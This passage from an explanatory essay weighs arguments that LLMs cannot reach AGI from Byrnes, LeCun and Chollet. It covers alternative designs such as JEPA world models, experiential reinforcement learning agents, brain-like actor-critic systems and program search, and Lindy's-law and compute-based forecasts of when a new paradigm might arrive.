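Even a modest number of new, correct theorems would refute the second premise for areas with a reliable checker. Byrnes replies that human mathematicians invented their subject without proof assistants. They had to decide which definitions were worth having and which questions were worth asking, and a proof checker doesn't evaluate those choices.

Some evidence suggests that models are still weak at this sort of judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays both findings from MIT Technology Review. The findings describe the models of late 2026 and don't establish a permanent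 limit, but they are what one would expect if Byrnes's argument is right.

### Language models do not keep learning

Byrnes's second argument concerns what happens after a model makes a discovery.

1. An AGI must keep learning for years, including in fields that its original training data did not cover.
2. An LLM in use can store what it learns only as text in its prompt or notes, which is not enough for mastering a whole new field.
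3. The new knowledge must therefore enter the parameters, and in a new field the model's own output may be the only text to train on.
4. Training a model on its own output does not make it more knowledgeable.
5. An LLM therefore cannot learn as an AGI must.

The limits of prompts and notes are still in dispute. The fourth premise is easier to test, because in the simplest case it only requires arithmetic. An LLM draws its next token at random from the probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens these probabilities by replacing each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

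Say a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A large sample at temperature 1 contains 60% A and 40% B. Training raises the probability of whatever is in the sample, but the model already matches those proportions, so it has nothing to learn on average. In symbols, the average update is

Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x, and ∇ is the direction of change in the parameters. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the pushes in different directions cancel out. With a small sample they cancel only approximately. The model then drifts at random, and a rare answer that happens not to appear can gradually disappear.

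Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these to get 0.36 and 0.16, then rescales them to add up to 1. The result is about 69% for A and 31% for B. If the developer trains the model to match these new probabilities and then repeats the process, the split becomes about 84/16 and then 96/4. The model becomes almost certain of A without receiving any new information, even if B is the right answer.

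Byrnes expects a similar problem with more careful methods, such as letting the model think for a long time and training it only on its final conclusions. He grants that this might work a little, but he thinks the model would sometimes reach a wrong conclusion, learn it in training and then reason from it to further mistakes. He expects the model to become less capable in the long run.

The calculation changes once a test outside the model filters its outputs. Suppose that B is right and that the test accepts every B but only one A in ten. Of the answers that pass, 87% are B, and after a second round the figure is over 98%. The new information comes from the test, which might be a program's test suite, a laboratory measurement or a customer's decision to buy. One of Byrnes's commenters similarly argues that if AI agents did real intellectual work, including experiments and reviews with people,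 training on the results would be quite different from training on unchecked text.

Another commenter questions whether a single model needs to keep learning. Human knowledge grew over thousands of years because each generation taught the next. Similarly, a million copies of one Claude model could each gather a week of experience, and Anthropic could use the results to pretrain its successor. Byrnes answers that this amounts to a model fine-tuning itself. He seems right that training a successor still requires separating good lessons from bad ones. But a fresh training run lets developers leave out material that has since turned out to be wrong, which a continuously trained model would already have absorbed.

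A recent METR study gives indirect evidence that one generation of models can help build the next. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff said the models mostly assisted researchers rather than working autonomously. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

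This is help with research, which is different from a model learning its job. People still chose what to train on. A new generation of models also takes months to arrive. That might be fast enough for scientific progress, but not for an AI running a company, which has to learn within a week why its customers are leaving.

### Text leaves out the physical world and rewards memorised skill

LeCun and François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, object to what LLMs learn from. Their reasons differ but can be combined into one argument.

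1. Text leaves out much of what people and animals learn by watching the world and acting in it.
2. Training on huge amounts of text, followed by exams that resemble it, rewards stored skills more than the ability to learn new ones.
3. General intelligence needs both a grasp of physical cause and effect and the ability to learn new skills from little experience.
4. Training on text therefore does not lead to general intelligence.

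In Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). One of his examples is the question of whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many LLMs recommend walking because it is so close, even though the car has to get there too (*圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網). LeCun argues that an LLM can describe what might follow from an action by repeating patterns in text, but does not simulate the action.

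But developers no longer train only on text. Many frontier models also learn from images, and the robot planner described earlier started from a model that did. People who are blind from birth also become generally intelligent without any of the visual data that LeCun emphasises, although they learn by touching things and moving around. So the amount of sensory data can't be what matters most.

LeCun answers that adding other data to the same method has not worked well. He says that vision-language-action models, which extend LLMs to control robots, have basically failed. The same Taiwanese article cites VLATest, a 2025 study of seven such models, which found that a change in lighting or camera angle could sharply reduce their success. This is fair evidence that the robot models of that time were fragile, but weaker evidence against the method, because text models were also fragile when they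 were small and had less data.

Chollet's half of the argument has been tested more directly. In a 2024 talk, he argued that LLMs do well on benchmarks by memorising, and that human annotators patch the models' weak areas with superficial fixes that do not generalise. His ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to make memorising useless. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle.

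Reported scores of leading models on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026, so the low scores of 2025 did not reflect a permanent inability. The later models were still LLMs, but they were trained with much more reinforcement learning and reasoned for much longer than those Chollet had criticised in 2024.

It is less clear whether the rise reflects more efficient learning. Developers know the format and can train on huge numbers of similar puzzles, so a model may have memorised many common transformations and learned to search through combinations of them. That skill would be narrower than the ability to pick up any new task from a few examples. GPT-6 Astra also did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player must discover even the aim, which makes this explanation less plausible. Still, success on puzzles that take minutes can't show whether a model would master a new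 profession from a few months of experience, as people regularly do.

### How LeCun and Byrnes have restated their claims

LeCun still rejects the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, but he now concedes more about what they can do. He told Wired that they were becoming really good at writing code and would be useful wherever code helps, but that "it’s not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as relayed in The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, he called for new paradigms and said that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). That is milder than "doomed", but he was still describing LLMs as a dead end in July, so the phrase is weak evidence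 that his view has softened. His startup, AMI Labs, is building world models instead.

Byrnes used to say that LLMs would plateau. In the early 2026 interview, he withdrew the word because it implies that they will stop improving in every respect. He pointed out that chess engines have not plateaued, since they keep getting better at chess. He now claims that in some respects LLMs will never match the human brain. He also acknowledged that if he had been forced to guess in advance, he would probably have underestimated what LLMs can do today.

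The new wording is more accurate, but it makes his view harder to test, because rising scores on almost any benchmark are compatible with it. The clearest evidence against his view would be an LLM that develops a new field over many months, building new concepts on its own earlier ones, without people or an automatic checker to judge which are good. LeCun has set himself a nearer deadline, predicting that by early 2027 the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone, though he does not expect anyone to have a solution by then.

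## The designs proposed instead, and how they would work

LeCun, Byrnes and Chollet each expect a different design to succeed where LLMs fail. LeCun wants machines that predict the world in an abstract form and plan by search. Byrnes expects a reinforcement learner that works on the brain's principles, and Chollet favours a search through programs. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

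The designs differ in how they combine a world model with a policy, the part that selects an action given the task and what the agent has seen so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats the two as distinct but closely related abilities. An LLM agent is mainly a policy, since it reads the transcript and outputs the next command. LeCun's planners, by contrast, have a world model and often no learned policy.

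### LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture

A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this by predicting a representation of the scene, a list of numbers that can leave out such details. An encoder turns observations into representations, and a predictor estimates the representation of what comes next or is hidden. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the underlying hypothesis that the future is easier to predict in a learned representation space than in the original images.

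Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system at Meta in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video. The software hid patches of each clip, and the predictor had to work out how the encoder would represent them. Training minimised

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the positions of the missing patches. The double bars stand for the total absolute difference between prediction and target. Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder, and sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that training does not adjust the target.

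In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. Each action was seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The predictor learned how an action changes the representation of the scene. The recordings included failed attempts, and carried no rewards or task descriptions. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, chooses an action as follows:

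1. A person supplies a photograph of the desired outcome, and the encoder turns it into a representation.
2. The software samples 800 candidate actions at random.
3. The predictor estimates the representation that each would lead to.
4. The software keeps the candidates that end closest to the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
5. The robot carries out the best action, takes a new picture and starts again.

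The goal is therefore a picture outside the learned network that anyone can replace. LeCun's original 2022 proposal is more ambitious. Its cost module has a fixed part for built-in drives and a learned part that estimates future costs, while the robots so far use only the distance to the goal picture.

### How a representation can collapse

A JEPA can reach zero training error without learning anything useful. If its encoder gives every image the same representation, the predictor only has to output that one, and the model cannot distinguish a kitchen from a car park. LLMs do not have this problem because the text fixes the token they must predict, whereas a JEPA has to predict the output of a network that is still learning.

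V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse with the stop-gradient and the slow copy of the encoder. The copy's parameters are a running average of the encoder's own, so the target cannot quickly shift towards whatever is easiest to predict. This works in practice, but it is not well understood. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, point out that in general these methods do not minimise any well-defined objective. They replace them with an explicit penalty:

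L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the error in predicting the next representation, z. The second, SIGReg, applies to a whole batch of representations, Z, and λ sets its weight. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the numbers along each one form a bell curve. If the encoder gave every image the same representation, the numbers along each direction would be identical and the penalty would be large. The encoder therefore has to spread the representations out while keeping the next one predictable.

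LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It seems to learn some basic physics. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object in a simulation suddenly jumped to another place, but a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The model did worse than its rivals in the simplest test, moving between two rooms, possibly because such a plain world has too little variety to fill the many-dimensional bell curve that the penalty favours.

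Most of these models also predict a single future. If a car might turn left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error could fall between the two and match neither. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes predicting a probability distribution over future representations instead.

### What JEPA planners have done

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It always reached the given position. It picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for a planner based on the video generator Cosmos.

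But people had done part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also supplied a picture of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination, and the software moved from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers had also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta and several universities, tested the same kind of planner with only the final picture, and it failed every pick-and-place trial. The task requires intermediate movements that make the scene look less like the goal, and a planner that always chooses movements to reduce the difference from the goal won't make them. The researchers added another world model that predicts over longer periods and used its predictions as intermediate goals for the original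 one.

| System | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC alone | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with a higher level | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Octo | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0.5-DROID | 68% | 36% | Not reported |

π0.5-DROID is a vision-language-action model, the kind that LeCun says has basically failed. It nearly matched the two-level planner on the cup. The comparison is loose, since π0.5-DROID received its goals in words rather than pictures, and the two-level planner used about 77 times less training data. The result still makes LeCun's verdict look premature.

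The higher level in that system uses the same representations as the lower one. In October 2026, Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, gave each level its own representations in *H-JEPA*. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. When the three levels shared representations, it did only about half as well. The higher levels retained the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, although nobody had specified which to keep. Leg movements are too fast to predict far ahead, so representing them is of little use at a level that predicts further into the future.

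This kind of abstraction depended on some parts of the scene changing much faster than others, and little of it appeared in the datasets on handling objects. Adding a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%. For real robot video, Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of the plans offline and did not run them on a robot.

Long tasks remain difficult. *PILOT* (2026) describes how a planner can settle in a state that looks like the goal even though the robot hasn't finished the job. To address this, it adds a video model that generates intermediate goals and a learned policy that proposes actions to consider. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's encoder and studies how the predictor improves with more parameters and robot demonstrations.

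LeCun's argument about accumulating errors also applies to his own design. Assran and colleagues list such errors among their model's limitations, because each predicted representation becomes the input for the next prediction. Their system deals with this much as a coding agent does, by acting, checking the result and planning again. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length.

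LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is trying to turn this research into products and has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News. It wants to build systems that understand the world, remember, reason and plan, and it hopes to work with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics. Its longer-term aim is a "universal world model", for which LeCun has given no definite date. The published results are far from that. They concern mazes and objects on a table, and no one has shown that these planners can learn a profession or manage a project.

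### Agents that learn from their own experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn from human data. Silver led the development of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. They propose agents that differ from chatbots in four ways. The agents would learn over months or years instead of in separate conversations, and would use sensors, software and machines as well as text. Their rewards would come from the measurable effects of their actions, and they would plan by predicting those effects, not necessarily in human language.

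A fitness assistant built to Silver and Sutton's design would measure the user's heart rate, sleep and activity over months, whereas an ordinary chatbot learns from people who judge whether its advice sounds good. The user would state a goal in words, and a neural network would combine the measurements into a reward, a number that reflects the goal and that the agent tries to maximise. If the user later said that the results were disappointing, training would adjust this network.

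In the notation of Zhu, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

max over π of E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t. The expectation averages over different environments and tasks. Unlike the objective in pretraining, this one contains no human demonstration.

The clearest working examples come from games. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman performance in several games without being given the rules. MuZero learned a world model that predicts only what it needs for planning. It turns the current position into a vector. For each move it considers, it predicts the next vector and any immediate reward, and estimates the new position's value, meaning how much reward is still to come. A tree search explores the most promising sequences of moves.

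Suppose one move earns a reward of 1 and leads to a position worth 5, while another earns nothing and leads to a position worth 8. If future rewards count for 90% as much as immediate ones, the moves are worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so MuZero would favour the second. After the game, training brings its predictions closer to what happened. The Dreamer systems also learn a world model, but they use it to generate imagined experience for training a policy, which then chooses actions without a search.

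MuZero used no human games or text, but a general agent would probably not start from nothing, and Silver and Sutton don't insist that it should. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Human proofs made up about a thousandth of the total, although they may have mattered much more than that because they came first.

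Today's LLMs also learn partly from reward, so the boundary between them and this kind of agent is hard to draw. But their practice tasks usually end within hours, and Silver and Sutton want learning to continue throughout the agent's life. Sutton has sketched one way to do this in an architecture called OaK (for "options and knowledge"). The agent would notice a useful feature of its situation, such as an open door, set itself the goal of bringing it about, and learn a behaviour that achieves it. It would then learn what that behaviour leads to and use it as a single step in longer plans. OaK is still a vision, and it needs neural networks that can keep learning reliably, which researchers don't yet know how to build.

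The bigger difficulty is getting enough experience. MuZero could play millions of games and start again after each defeat. Zhu notes that real environments often lack both cheap, resettable trials and accurate simulators, so learning from scratch may be too expensive. An agent learning to run a company, for example, couldn't practise on a million real ones. It would have to learn a lot from each attempt or practise in a very good world model. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

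### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Byrnes describes his design in *Foom & Doom 2* as a form of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning" that nobody has invented yet. He expects it to resemble MuZero more than LLMs. He uses "brain-like" to mean that it would use the tricks that let people invent science and carry out large projects. It would not be a copy of a particular brain, and it need not have human drives.

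The design has four parts. A world model learns from scratch to predict what the system will observe. An actor proposes possible thoughts and plans. A critic, or value function, estimates how good each plan is. A reward function provides the signal the critic learns from. Byrnes locates the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which treat eating when hungry as good and pain as bad. Programmers would write an AI's reward function in code.

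Imagine a hungry person who thinks of walking to a bakery. Her world model predicts fresh bread, her critic rates the plan highly, and she sets off. The bakery turns out to be closed. In the usual mathematics of such systems, the critic then learns from the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward she receives, V(s) is how good the critic thought her situation was, V(s′) is its estimate of the new situation, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Suppose that standing outside the bakery had a value of 5, the disappointment brings no reward, and the new situation is worth 1. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 5 = −4.1. A critic that corrects a tenth of each error would lower its estimate from 5 to 4.59, and the plan would look a little less attractive next time.

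The goal is therefore split between two components. The reward function defines what counts as good, but the critic's learned estimates determine which plan the system follows at a given moment. Those estimates can conflict with the reward function, as they did in the bakery example.

Such a system could read everything on the internet, but it would use text differently from an LLM. In pretraining, as Byrnes puts it, observing that the next letter is "a" turns directly into a tendency to output "a". He thinks nothing in the brain does this. Hearing a sentence changes what a person expects others to say, but to speak she must send commands to her own mouth. In his example, someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but she will join the queue only if she already wants some. People also copy one another for social reasons, which Byrnes attributes to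 innate drives. A brain-like AGI could therefore predict human conversation very well without any tendency to talk or act like a person.

To illustrate how much LLMs depend on imitation, Byrnes makes up probabilities that a model will produce a difficult proof at different stages of training. A model with random parameters might succeed with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to 30%. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement. But much of pretraining's share comes from learning to produce readable text at all. The final factor of 30, from reinforcement learning, turns a model that rarely finds the proof into one that often does. Byrnes also says that the balance could change if developers use much more reinforcement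 learning.

The human brain is the only working example of this design. In MuZero, a learned world model, a value estimate and planning work well together, but only in narrow domains. Byrnes's proposal is harder to test than LeCun's because it is missing the learning algorithm, which he thinks matters most. Its most definite claim is that capable behaviour would come from planning and reward, without imitation learning.

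### Program search guided by neural networks

Chollet thinks of learning a new skill as finding a program. To solve an ARC-AGI puzzle, his proposed system would search for a short program that turns every example input into its matching output, then run that program on the test grid. Two or three examples can be enough to find the right program, whereas a neural network usually needs many more to learn a rule from scratch.

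The main obstacle is the number of possible programs. With 100 basic operations, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, programs of six steps. Chollet proposes using a neural network to predict which operations are promising, as an experienced programmer would. Narrowing the choice to five operations at each step leaves 5⁶, or 15,625, programs. But if the right operation is among the five 90% of the time, all six right operations are included in only about 53% of cases, and the search has to be widened for the rest.

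Chollet also proposes that the system save useful pieces of programs in a growing library. DreamCoder, an earlier academic system from a project led by Kevin Ellis, builds such a library. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, then turns fragments that recur in the solutions into new operations, so a program that once took 20 steps may take only four. It also trains its neural network on programs it has found or made up, so that the network guesses better in the next round.

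In 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the laboratory Ndea to combine this kind of search with deep learning. Much of the public evidence for the idea comes from other people, many of whose systems use an LLM to guide the search. In 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved 50% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, far more than GPT-4o could solve by answering directly. AlphaEvolve works similarly, but tests its programs with an evaluator instead of example grids.

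In program-search systems, examples or a scoring program define the goal, and whichever program passes the test determines the output. A system that used only program search would need almost no human text, though people would still choose its basic operations. When an LLM guides the search, most of the ideas come from human text. LLMs' high scores on ARC-AGI-2 show that a separate program search is no longer necessary to do well on such puzzles, but it might still be a cheaper or more reliable way to solve them.

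It is less clear how program search would become a general agent, because many tasks come with neither examples nor a way of scoring the answer. The system could write a program that simulates its surroundings, correct the program whenever a prediction fails, and plan by running it. GPT-6 Astra did something close to this with the programs it wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 maze, which suggests that Chollet's design is partly a skill LLMs can acquire.

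### World models built from language models

LLMs and world models overlap, although LeCun and his followers often present world models as the alternative. Zhu points out that text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. A model has to predict an outcome to complete "she dropped the glass and it", and infer an action from its result to complete "the glass was in pieces because she had". Next-token prediction can therefore teach some of what a world model needs, at least for events that people write about.

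*Qwen-AgentWorld* uses a language model to simulate computer environments. The model receives a description of the environment, the history so far and an agent's latest action, and writes what the environment would return. It covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web pages and Android phones, and represents screens as structured text. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts that the computer will run out of memory and writes the error message. In another, an agent taps "Buy Now", and the model writes the code for the checkout page.

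Developers can also have the simulator create conditions that would be hard to arrange on a real machine. For example, it can return incomplete search results so that the agent learns to look further. In the Qwen Team's tests, practice in the simulator led to larger gains than practice in real environments alone. All of this happens in words and code, so *Qwen-AgentWorld* provides little evidence about whether a language model could predict how a cup will slide across a table.

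JEPAs and language models can also work together. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to an LLM, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other models of its size on several tests. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's representations to a vision-language-action model, which raised its success rate by 7.4% on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. In a test with a real robot, the combined model did better than the original with a fifth as many training examples. The first AGI could therefore use a JEPA to perceive the world and still do most of its reasoning in an LLM.

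### How closely each design resembles an LLM

The table compares each design in its purest form with an LLM trained mainly on human text and run in an ordinary harness. "Open" means that the proposal doesn't settle the question. JEPA planners are most like LLMs in architecture, since V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel are both built from transformers, but architecture is probably the least important of the five points of comparison. Program search would resemble today's agents much more closely if an LLM did the guessing, as would an agent that learns from experience if it started with human text.

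| System | Architecture | Objective | Data | Medium of reasoning | Overall system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's LLM agents | Same | Partly: imitation, then reward | Mostly the same, with synthetic text and the model's own attempts | Mostly the same: words and code | Same |
| LeCun's JEPA | Same so far | Partly: prediction, but of representations | Different: video and robot recordings | Different: vectors | Different: a world model and a search |
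| Silver and Sutton's experiential agent | Open | Different: reward from the world | Mostly different: the agent's own experience | Open | Partly: uses tools, but never stops learning |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Open: not yet invented | Different: prediction for the world model, reward for behaviour | Partly: can study text without imitating it | Different: plans in a learned world model | Different: actor, critic, world model and reward function |
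| Chollet's program search | Partly: a neural network guides the search | Different: programs that fit the examples | Different: tasks and earlier solutions | Partly: code, but not prose | Partly: resembles a propose-and-check system |

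## Forecasting which design arrives first

None of the proposed alternatives to LLMs is close to being general. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this doesn't imply that AGI is a long way off, though many people who doubt that LLMs will reach AGI believe it does. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he asks how much of today's technology a new design would have to replace. He frames this as a question of how recent the last common ancestor of AGI and LLMs will be, if AGI needs a new paradigm. For comparison, all of today's chatbots descend from the transformer of 2017, and they share only much older ancestors with most other neural networks.

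Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, because that seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on computer hardware. In his reading of their views, LeCun accepts that the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

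This family tree is slightly too simple. Alexander treats the transformer and the LLM as a single step, although LeCun's V-JEPA 2 is a transformer but not an LLM. Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm might branch off before deep learning. Technologies also merge much more easily than species do, and a system that combined a JEPA with an LLM would descend from both.

### What Lindy's law implies

To estimate when a new paradigm might arrive, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. One way to derive it is to assume that we are looking at a random moment in the thing's life. Let a be its age and R the number of years it has left. The share of its life that has already passed, a/(a + R), is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts more than t further years whenever that share is below a/(a +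 t), so

P(R > t) = a/(a + t)

and the chance that something replaces it within t years is t/(a + t). This reaches 25% when t is a third of a. For the nine-year-old transformer, that gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it takes a little over five.

Alexander points out that three to five years is about as long as people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI think it will take. Even someone who is sure that AGI needs another breakthrough as big as the transformer should therefore take seriously the possibility of AGI by the early 2030s.

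The table applies the formula to most of the landmarks on Alexander's timeline, counting from 2026. He gives the 25% and 50% figures for deep learning and the transformer, and the rest are calculated the same way.

| Landmark | Age in years | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
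| Transformer and LLM (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

If there is a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer within three years (third column), there is also a 25% chance that none will appear for 27 years (last column). The law is a good reason not to be certain that a new paradigm is decades away, but it gives no particular reason to expect one soon.

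### Problems with the calculation

The result depends heavily on the starting event. Someone who thinks AGI needs only one more step as large as chain of thought would give that step a 25% chance of arriving within eight months. Someone who thinks the field went wrong with the multi-layer perceptron would give the missing step the same chance within 20 years. We can't use Lindy's law to decide which of them is right about the size of that step. The landmarks also get closer together towards the present, with gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Progress may have accelerated, but people also tend to remember smaller steps when they are recent.

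A successor to the transformer might not lead to AGI, either. Deep learning and the transformer were both major advances, but neither led immediately to AGI. Suppose a successor has an even chance of being enough, and developers then need two years to turn it into AGI. The successor would have to arrive within three years for AGI to follow within five. The chance of that is 25%, so the chance of reaching AGI this way within five years is half that, or 12.5%. If every successor led to AGI at once, the chance would be 36%.

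Alexander expects the delay to be short because developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the data centres. That seems right for a design that runs well on the same hardware, but it is less clear for one that needs years of real-world experience, as Silver and Sutton's agents might.

Fields can also slow down as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Alexander replies that fields usually attract more researchers too, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and he expects AI systems to add to the effort, so he treats the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the time until replacement. A constant rate of discovery contradicts Lindy's law, under which the yearly chance of replacement falls as a technology ages, but the difference is small in the near term. With the same nine-year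 median, a constant rate gives a 25% chance of replacement within 3.7 years instead of 3, and a 75% chance within 18 years instead of 27.

The number of new researchers looking for a replacement matters more. Alexander himself thinks the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stall, he expects the companies to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have before progress resumes where it stopped. But then the date depends on when LLMs stall, which can't be predicted from the age of the transformer. A few months also seems optimistic given the current alternatives. LeCun's planners move cups and boxes, and Byrnes's design still lacks its learning algorithm.

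### Byrnes's dates and computing estimates

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes uses judgement rather than a formula to estimate that the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or roughly between 2030 and 2050, and adds that nobody knows. He won't rule out 2030 because, by his reckoning, it took only five years to get from no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4. A new paradigm could move faster, since the data centres and trained engineers already exist. But given where he thinks researchers are now, he doubts they will succeed in under five years.

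Byrnes's other estimates are much further from the mainstream. He guesses that human-level AGI running at human speed will need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. He bases this largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. He also suggests a training run 1,000 times smaller than those of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would be about 2 × 10²². Ten chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish in 23 days at full speed, which is close to the couple of weeks he expects training to take.

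He also expects that it will take very little research to get from the first impressive version to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years of research, done over zero to two years. He says the scenario *AI 2027* implies millions of person-years for the same step.

Byrnes's reason is that imitation gives an LLM useful abilities early, whereas a brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled human is hard, but going well past that level takes little extra work. Similarly, developers would have solved most of the problems with a brain-like system by the time it could use language and do intellectual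 work that LLMs can't. If they got stuck after that, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers for details of how the brain works. They could also give the system more artificial neurons, run it faster or copy it.

If Byrnes is right, the first AGI may look like an obscure research project until shortly before it succeeds. Poor results from today's alternatives to language models would then be only weak evidence that those alternatives are far from AGI. But we would also expect poor results if no successor were close, so his forecast is hard to test in advance.

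The commenter who expects developers to combine early versions with LLMs also disputes the speed. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero gained roughly two to four standard deviations of human playing skill for every tenfold increase in computing power. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations, would therefore take about 30 to 300 times as much computing power. When AI matches the best humans in general, the commenter expects a slower gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held, the same climb would take almost 40,000 times as much.

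Byrnes replies that a slow rise would require a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. The commenter suggests that the bottleneck could be inefficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human lifetime of learning, and improving the algorithm would take time. This seems plausible, because the first working version of an algorithm is rarely efficient. If the first system needed a huge data centre, it would probably come from a large company, and the years spent making it more efficient would give outsiders some warning.

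### Would someone have found it already?

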